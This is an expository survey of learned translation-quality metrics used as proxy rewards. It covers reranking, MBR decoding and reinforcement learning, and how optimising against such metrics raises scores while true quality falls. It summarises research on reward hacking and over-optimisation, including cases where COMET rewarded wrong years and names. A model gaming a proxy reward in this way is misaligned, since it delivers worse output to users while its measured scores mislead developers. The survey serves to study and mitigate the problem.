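# Learned quality-estimation models as reward signals, and the risk of optimising against a metric

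## Quality-estimation models and how they steer a translation system

Quality estimation (QE) is the task of predicting how good a translation is from the source text and the translation, without a human reference translation. It is usually done by a neural network trained on human ratings. Developers of machine translation first used such networks to measure their systems, because a computed score costs far less than paying translators to read the output. They now use the same scores to change the output. A developer can generate a hundred translations of a sentence and keep the one that scores highest, or train the system until its translations score higher on average. The score is then a proxy for the quality that readers want, and it can rise while the quality of the translations stays the same or falls.

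A learned metric is a network trained on human ratings to score outputs, with or without a reference. A QE model is a learned metric that needs no reference. A scoring model serves as a reward model when developers select or train a generating system to score higher on it. Its score is then a proxy reward, a substitute for true quality, which nobody can compute. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy reward so far that true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Reward hacking, a narrower term, means gaining reward through outputs that exploit an error in the reward model.

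### From human ratings to a learned metric

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, describe the main ways of collecting human judgements of a translation. In post-editing, a professional translator repairs the text with as few changes as possible, and the number of changes measures how bad it was. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator, who may be a bilingual layperson, gives the whole translation a number from 0 to 100. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) asks more of the annotator. A professional translator marks each stretch of text that is wrong (an error span), labels its category, such as fluency or accuracy, and rates its severity as minor, major or critical. A fixed rule then turns the marks into a number. Guerreiro and colleagues use

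$$e = c_{\text{minor}} + 5\,c_{\text{major}} + 10\,c_{\text{critical}}, \qquad \text{score} = \max\left(0, \frac{25 - e}{25}\right),$$

where each $c$ counts the errors of that severity. Two minor errors and one major error give $e = 7$ and a score of 0.72; two critical errors and one major error bring the score to 0. The penalty total $e$ is better when lower, the converted score when higher.

Most public ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs contests between translation systems and pays people to rate the entries. One annotator's DA score of 70 may be another's 85, so the standard practice is to subtract each annotator's mean and divide by that annotator's standard deviation before training a network on the scores. Guerreiro and colleagues then rescale the results to between 0 and 1, where 0 is the average normalised score of translations that every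 annotator rated 0, and 1 is the average for those that every annotator rated 100. Their training data contain about 1 million DA ratings over 36 language pairs and 176,000 MQM ratings over 14. Critical errors are rare in contest entries, so the team also created some, for instance by replacing a translation with a random sentence or by repeating a fragment of it up to ten times.

A learned metric is a function from texts to a number, $\hat{y} = M(s, t, r)$, where $s$ is the source, $t$ the translation and $r$ the reference, if there is one. It usually has a pre-trained multilingual encoder, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. A small output layer maps these vectors to a single score, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between that score and the score a human gave. The metrics in common use differ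 in their inputs and in whether a higher score means a better or worse translation.

| Metric | Input besides the translation | Scale | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | reference | about 0 to 1 | higher |
| COMET | source and reference | about 0 to 1 | higher |
| CometKiwi | source only | about 0 to 1 | higher |
| xCOMET | source, reference or both | 0 to 1 | higher |
| MetricX | source, with or without reference | 0 to 25 | lower |

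Researchers often report the 0-to-1 scores multiplied by 100. Google's MetricX keeps the MQM penalty range, so 25 is the worst score. Its latest version learns from both DA and MQM ratings. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a single output layer for both, with a label in the input to indicate which type of score to predict.

### How xCOMET works

A score alone doesn't show a developer what is wrong with a translation. xCOMET, which Guerreiro and colleagues released in versions with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, also marks the error spans. Its encoder feeds two output layers. One produces the sentence score, and the other labels each token of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. The program then joins neighbouring error tokens into a span and assigns it the severity of its worst token.

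Training combines the two tasks in one loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,(y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}$ penalises wrong token labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The team trained on DA scores alone at first, then on MQM data with nearly all the weight on token labels ($\lambda = 0.983$). They finished on about 25,000 carefully annotated MQM samples, plus synthetic hallucinations, with the weight back on the sentence score ($\lambda = 0.055$).

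When a reference is available, xCOMET runs three times, once with the source, once with the reference and once with both. It also computes a fourth score from its own predicted spans by the MQM rule above. The final score is a weighted average of the four, with weights of 1/9, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/9. Without a reference, xCOMET can do only the source run, so it acts as a QE model. Guerreiro and colleagues compared the larger model's spans with the annotators' on news translations from WMT's 2022 contest. They used F1, which combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that the model marks. F1 fell modestly, from 0.280 with references to 0.255 without.

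xCOMET's developers also used a tool to insert errors into good translations and counted how often xCOMET found nothing wrong. On Chinese–English, the larger model found no errors in 0.2% of translations with reversed negations and 2.9% of those with swapped numbers, but in 10.7% of those with added text and 17.0% of those where another model had filled in masked words. More than 90% of detached hallucinations, which are translations wholly unrelated to the source, scored under 10 out of 100. These are good results for a metric, but researchers chose the errors in advance, and some were of the same kind as the synthetic errors in the training data.

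### Ways a score can steer generation

A quality-estimation score can be used even before training, to filter the data. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) scored every sentence pair in two large training sets with COMET-QE, an earlier reference-free member of the COMET family, and kept only the highest-scoring ones. The best subset was 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs for English–German and 300,000 of more than 40 million for English–French. With more than 500,000 pairs, the English–German system got worse on every metric they tracked. Filtering is a mild use of the score because it only selects from existing text.

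Reranking acts at the other end, when the system is already trained. The system produces $N$ candidate translations of a source sentence, a set $\bar{Y}$, and a QE model picks one:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{RR}} = \arg\max_{y \in \bar{Y}} M_{\text{QE}}(y).$$

Researchers who work on chat assistants call the same procedure best-of-$n$ sampling. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, which generates one translation by taking the most probable next token at each step.

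Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also starts from a set of candidates, but it uses a metric that needs a reference and lets the other candidates play that part. The winner is the candidate with the best average score:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in \bar{Y}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u\left(y^{(j)}, y\right),$$

where $u(y^{(j)}, y)$ is the metric's score for $y$ when $y^{(j)}$ is the reference. The reasoning is that a good translation should resemble many of the things the system might have written, while a freak error resembles few of them.

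Take the German sentence *Der Zug fährt um acht Uhr ab* ("The train leaves at eight o'clock") and three sampled translations, with invented scores:

| Candidate | QE score | A as reference | B as reference | C as reference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train leaves at eight o'clock. | 0.85 | – | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B: The train departs at eight. | 0.83 | 0.88 | – | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| C: The train leaves at night. | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | – | 0.64 |

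Reranking returns C, because in this example the QE model overrates a fluent sentence with the wrong time in it. MBR decoding returns A, which has the highest average, 0.80. (The formula also compares each candidate with itself, but that adds roughly the same amount to every row.) MBR decoding's protection against such errors depends on the sample. If two of the three candidates had read "at night", one of them could well have had the highest average. With 100 candidates, the number Ramos and colleagues used, MBR decoding also needs about 10,000 metric calls per sentence, compared with 100 for reranking.

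Both methods leave the translation system itself alone. Reinforcement learning changes it. The system translates a sentence, the reward model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters $\theta$ so that well-scored translations become more probable. The objective is the expected reward,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(\hat{y})\right],$$

with $x$ the source sentence and $R$ the reward model's score. Ramos and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the system. They found that reinforcement learning often beat reranking, and that a reference-free reward worked surprisingly well. Their yardsticks were automatic metrics, among them COMET and COMET-QE, the same models that supplied the rewards. Scores on word-overlap metrics rose too, which makes it less likely that the gain was only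 an artefact of the reward.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for straying too far from the starting system. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the output distribution of the starting system and $\pi$ that of the optimised one. It is zero when the two are identical. If the starting system chose between two translations with equal probability and the optimised one prefers the first nine times in ten, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The training objective becomes $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}$, and the developer chooses $\beta$: a large value keeps the system close to where it began.

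Preference optimisation achieves a similar result without a reward at every step. The developer samples several translations, uses the metric to label one as better and another as worse, and trains the system on the pairs. In its best-known form, direct preference optimisation, the loss falls as the better translation becomes more probable relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against the starting system's. The metric is used only to label the pairs, but the system still trains on any labels it gets wrong.

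### How well current metrics agree with human raters

All of these methods assume that the score tracks human judgement, an assumption WMT tests every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compares 48 automatic raters with human annotators. Most of the human ratings followed Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which the annotator marks errors as in MQM, but without categorising them, and then sets an overall score on a slider from 0 to 100.

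Lavie and colleagues measured metrics' agreement with human judgements separately for whole systems and single segments. For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares two translation systems at a time and checks whether the metric scores and human ratings show the same system to be better, with the same statistical confidence. For segments, they compared different translations of the same source passage and counted how often the metric ordered a pair the same way as the humans did, including ties. The figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs with reference translations.

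| Automatic rater | Reference | Whole systems | Single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, given a rating prompt | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (compares word vectors) | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF (counts shared character sequences) | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand (reads the translation only) | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
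| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |

Random guessing would order about half the pairs of whole systems correctly, so CometKiwi-22 did barely better than chance. Chance accuracy is lower for segments because of ties. A control metric that uses only the source, and so gives every translation of a passage the same score, reached 0.193, which should be roughly the share of pairs that the humans tied. Guessing an order for every pair would then score about 0.40, because it would get half of the untied pairs right. The best metric in the contest reached 0.558.

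Sentinel-cand, built as a probe, receives neither the source nor a reference, so it cannot measure whether a translation is faithful. In the table, it still comes out slightly ahead of CometKiwi-22, a QE model that does receive the source. A fair part of measured QE performance can evidently come from how the translation reads on its own.

These numbers are not typical of learned metrics, which had comfortably beaten chrF and similar metrics in earlier years. Lavie and colleagues call the reversal surprising and point to deliberately difficult source texts, paragraph-length segments and a wider range of languages. Some contest systems had also been trained to optimise the metrics being tested, a problem known as metric interference. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the organisers warn that automatic rankings may favour systems that use reranking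 or MBR decoding.

Locating errors proved harder than scoring translations. xCOMET's larger version reached an average character-level F1 of 12.6% against the human error spans, while a second human annotator reached 47.5% on the 14 language pairs that had one. Human annotators also disagree considerably, with the second annotator reaching only 12.0% on English–Japanese, so a network trained on their annotations also learns the noise in them.

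For its conference on 28–29 October 2026, WMT (2026) replaced both rating schemes with one called cESA and added a task in which metrics must identify segments that need no correction. Under cESA, annotators see the surrounding document and three systems' outputs side by side, mark the errors, and give a score from 0 to 100. The reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, gives the subtitle of the findings as "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If that holds for ranking whole systems, it is a change from 2025, when GPT-4.1 led. It would also matter for steering, because reranking and training call the metric many thousands of times, and a small open model would need little compute for each call.

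### Why agreement on ordinary outputs is not enough

Reranking depends on the weaker of the two kinds of agreement, because it picks the best of a hundred translations of one sentence rather than the best of twenty systems. Those translations all come from the same system, so they probably differ less than the contest entries do.

A metric's correlation on a test set doesn't show how much a rare scoring fault will matter once a system is optimised against that metric. Suppose a system makes a certain kind of error in one translation out of a thousand, and the metric scores that error higher than a correct translation. The fault is nearly invisible on a test set of ordinary outputs because so few segments contain the error. But if the system draws 100 candidates per sentence and a reranker keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one candidate contains the error is $1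 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, and the reranker picks it whenever it appears. The share of sentences with the error therefore rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. Reinforcement learning can go further and make the error the system's standard output. A KL penalty discourages this, since turning a one-in-a-thousand output into a certainty means a KL divergence of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ per sentence, but a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty.

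The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in 1975, that statistical regularities in monetary data tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified four ways this happens, each of which has a counterpart in translation.

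The regressional variant requires only noise in the score. A score is true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score also favours candidates whose error happened to raise it. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the best-scoring of 100 candidates lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in score, but only 1.5 above it in quality. In this case, reranking still improves quality, though by less than it raises the score, and adding more candidates would never make the translations worse.

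The extremal variant is one way quality can actually decline. The link between score and quality holds over the range of outputs that people rated, but breaks outside it. Nearly all rated translations are in the language the user asked for, so a metric has few examples from which to learn that any other language is a failure. If training pushes a system far from ordinary output, it may produce fluent text in the wrong language or script, where the score is a poor guide to quality. This weakness appears even in text that was not selected for its score. Some systems in the 2025 contest wrote Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic, among other failures. Lavie and colleagues checked how well each rater could detect catastrophic translations, those that humans scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, the second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, compared with 55% for CometKiwi-22 and 42%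 for COMET-22. Controlled experiments have since measured how far one can push a score before quality declines.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, score and quality are correlated because they share a common cause, so raising the score does not improve quality. Strong translation systems tend to preserve meaning and also to produce tidy punctuation and a professional register. A metric can learn to reward the punctuation and register, and its scores will still be right most of the time on ordinary outputs. Training a weak system to imitate these features raises its score but leaves its mistranslations in place. Sentinel-cand has only such surface features to go on, and its performance suggests that there is a lot of room to raise scores this way.

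The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own aims. If a client pays a translation agency by QE score, the agency gains by learning which phrasings the metric overrates, whether or not they serve the reader. An entrant in a contest with automatic rankings has the same incentive to tune a system to the ranking metric. A network under training has no such aims, so strictly it does not fit the definition. The practical result can still look much the same, because training reinforces any overrated phrasing the system happens to produce, even if nobody knows the flaw exists.

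## How true quality rises and then falls: a controlled experiment

To find when a rising score stops improving the output, researchers have to measure true quality at every stage of optimisation. Human raters could do this, but the differences are small and a curve needs many measurements, so the labels would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the raters.

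Their experiment concerns a language model that follows written instructions, not a translation system. The substitute for the raters, which they call the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and came from an earlier project that trained it on human preferences. Within the experiment, its score is the truth by definition. The team sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and labelled whichever had the higher gold score as the better one, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They kept a tenth for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. (Two even smaller proxies barely beat chance, and the team dropped them.)

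They then optimised a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores throughout. Zero on either scale is the starting system's average, and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

### The two curves

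Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised system and the starting one. After trying several formulas, they settled on one for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gold score and the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own pair of values.

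The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The score returns to its starting level at $e \approx 2.7$ times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right for very small amounts of training, as the team acknowledge.

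Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence that one can calculate without running anything. Rank all the outputs the starting system might produce by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score no higher than the output in question. For a random output, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and so

$$\text{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

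With $n = 128$, this is $4.85 - 0.99 = 3.86$ nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and $d$ is 1.96. To see how slowly the curve turns, take the invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

| Candidates | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer would have to draw about 24 million candidates to lose the whole gain, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Drawing a few hundred too many therefore wastes computing time but does little harm. Reinforcement learning does not slow the divergence in this way, and in the unpenalised runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

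Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, and the gold score followed the prediction, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the divergence formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the system is unlikely to produce the same output twice in $n$ draws. If the system has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. Short sentences with a handful of plausible translations are closer to this case than long free-form answers are, so the formula probably overstates how far reranking shifts the distribution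 of translations for short sentences.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also started to fall at a much larger divergence. Some changes to a system increase the divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

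The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests it on direct preference optimisation and related methods, using the share of comparisons won, as judged by GPT-4, as the gold score. Gao's formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ shape, fitted about as well, so the logarithm in Gao's formula may not be important.

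### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore gave the same early gain per unit of distance, but the gold score started to fall at a greater distance. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

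More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

The size of the model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The team tested only these two sizes.

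They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A system that learns from $M$ comparisons and moves at most $K$ nats from its starting point can then gain no more than

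$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit. Moving further than the data support brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation, so $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Doubling the data justifies another 0.69 nats, which for best-of-$n$ means about twice as many candidates.

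To test this, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached. With the smallest proxy, a linear function of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did about as well for that proxy, at 99.0%, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better for the two larger ones. Returns diminish quickly under either formula, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. The team also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples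 instead of training a system.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

To limit over-optimisation, a developer can stop training early or subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Gao and colleagues trained with penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the system had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the run settle closer to the start, with the same gold score that the unpenalised run had at that distance, so the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. The team caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

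Not everyone accepts this as a general rule. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance but requires more training steps. In later experiments, the penalty has mostly had a modest effect. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), penalties of several strengths kept the gold score rising only near the starting system. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning the penalty's strength improved the gold score, but retraining the reward model, with a correction for the system's changed outputs, improved it more.

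The choice of anchor may matter more than the penalty's strength. The penalty usually measures distance from a fixed anchor, the original system. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the anchor with the current system worked better than either a weaker penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. It suggests that a moving anchor keeps the system near the good region it has just found, which a weaker pull towards the original cannot do. If that is right, the claim that a KL penalty has the same effect as stopping early applies to a fixed anchor, but not to every use of KL divergence.

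*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a penalty narrows the search but leaves the wrong objective in place, which is a reason to expect little from the fixed version. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale training runs dropped the penalty altogether. Those runs used rewards computed by fixed rules, which is possible when an answer can be checked. No such rule exists for translation quality, so their success is weak grounds for removing the penalty when the reward is a learned metric.

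Collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy attacks the objective itself. Suppose one covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Every stage adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some number of stages, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) gives a rough idea of that number. In simulations with a gold model, over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after the third.

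### Why selection overstates quality

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from noise alone, the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Let an output's score be its quality plus an independent error, $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 candidates scores about $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.55$. For its expected quality, Gao and colleagues give the identity

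$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(E)},$$

here in the form it takes when both means are zero. With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The winner's expected quality is 1.77, and the other 1.77 points are luck.

More candidates still help here, as the highest-scoring of 1,000 has a score of 4.58 and an expected quality of 2.29. But quality can fall if the proxy greatly overrates some bad outputs. If we change the example so that one output in a thousand has a score of 10 and a quality of −5, such an output is selected whenever it is among the candidates.

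| Candidates | Flawed output wins | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.51 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −2.32 |

Quality rises while ordinary selection has the larger effect, and falls once the flaw appears often enough to outweigh it. The score rises in every row of the table, so it doesn't reveal the decline. Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients similarly, attributing part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to noise and most of $\beta$ to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. They give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

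An imperfect proxy does not always produce this shape. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same constant for every output. It still ranks outputs correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the slope of true quality under best-of-$n$ changes sign at most once. Quality can then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a more pessimistic result by constructing a case in which the shortfall from the best achievable quality grows with $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's error.

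### When the error has heavy tails

All the examples so far assume that extreme scores are very rare, and the ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ in the bound of Aouad and colleagues depends on this. For a normal distribution, moving $K$ nats can raise the average by at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$, and the best choice, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. (Best-of-100 uses 3.6 nats and reaches 2.51 standard deviations, close to the ceiling of 2.69.) The second term comes from the average of $e^{tx}$, which is finite for a normal variable. For a heavy-tailed distribution, whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, that average is infinite for every positive $t$, and the ceiling disappears.

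In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed a proxy reward equal to true quality plus a heavy-tailed error. Suppose the error exceeds a large value $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, and the system is changed so that 1% of its outputs have an error above 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. Such outputs used to be one in a billion, but the KL divergence from the original system is only 0.15 nats because the new system produces them just 1% of the time. If instead one output in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average reward still rises by at least 10, and the divergence drops to 0.0003 nats. With rarer and larger errors, the system can gain any amount of reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Quality hardly changes, because nearly all outputs are the same as before.

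A KL penalty of any fixed strength is useless against such a system, because the system incurs almost no penalty. If the error were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without bound.

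The proof shows that such systems exist but does not show that training will find them. The team think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The distributions looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous case on random text. A direct search for high-scoring sequences with the larger model found only ones that would greatly increase divergence. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

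So the catastrophic case is probably not what Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were instead dependent, and give an example in which a slight dependence is enough to make quality fall. In their example, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The score is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores almost all belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, expected quality therefore returns to its starting average of zero.

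For translation metrics, this is the more relevant danger. Errors cannot raise a score without limit if it has a fixed range, such as xCOMET's 0 to 1, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophe. But bounding the score does not prevent errors from clustering in bad translations. For rewards that must be unbounded, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalises making very rare outputs common. For a broad class of tails, this keeps the reward finite at any fixed divergence.

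### A gold standard that is itself a model

The main weakness of the experiment is that it measures true quality with another reward model, the gold model, which can also be wrong. The sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" show the problem. Among 10 candidates, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

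The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and a family of pretrained models, so they are likely to share some faults. An output that exploits a shared fault raises both scores and looks like an improvement. The gold score may therefore peak later than human opinion would. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models are correlated and that their set-up leaves out any gap between what raters mark as better and what people want.

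The same rise and fall occurs without an artificial judge. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already trained a system to summarise Reddit posts against a model of human preferences, and had people judge the results. Light optimisation produced summaries that the judges preferred. With further optimisation their preference declined, until they tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used best-of-$n$ to choose among answers to the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test, which need no judge, human or artificial, because each answer is either right or wrong. The share of correct answers first rose with $n$ and then fell.

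## Errors that COMET and BLEURT reward

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise a proxy reward before quality falls, but their curves don't show which outputs a proxy overrates. Several teams have found this out for translation metrics by deliberately optimising against one and reading the resulting translations. They found that COMET penalises a wrong number so lightly that other features of a translation easily outweigh the penalty, and that BLEURT gives certain texts a high score whatever the reference is.

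### Wrong numbers and names in COMET's choices

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, trained one system to translate from German to English and another for the reverse direction. For each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction, they drew 100 samples and used MBR decoding to choose among them, varying only the metric. They tried BLEU (which counts word sequences shared with a reference), chrF++ (a variant of chrF), and two versions of COMET, one trained on DA ratings and one on MQM.

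In one German source sentence, a musician called Green leaves his band in 1970. MBR decoding with chrF++ chose a translation with the right year, but with COMET it chose "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." In another sentence, the Algerian president Tebboune became "Tebboene". Most of the 100 samples had the correct year and name, and MBR decoding is supposed to filter out such rare errors. It failed because COMET scored the correct and incorrect versions almost the same.

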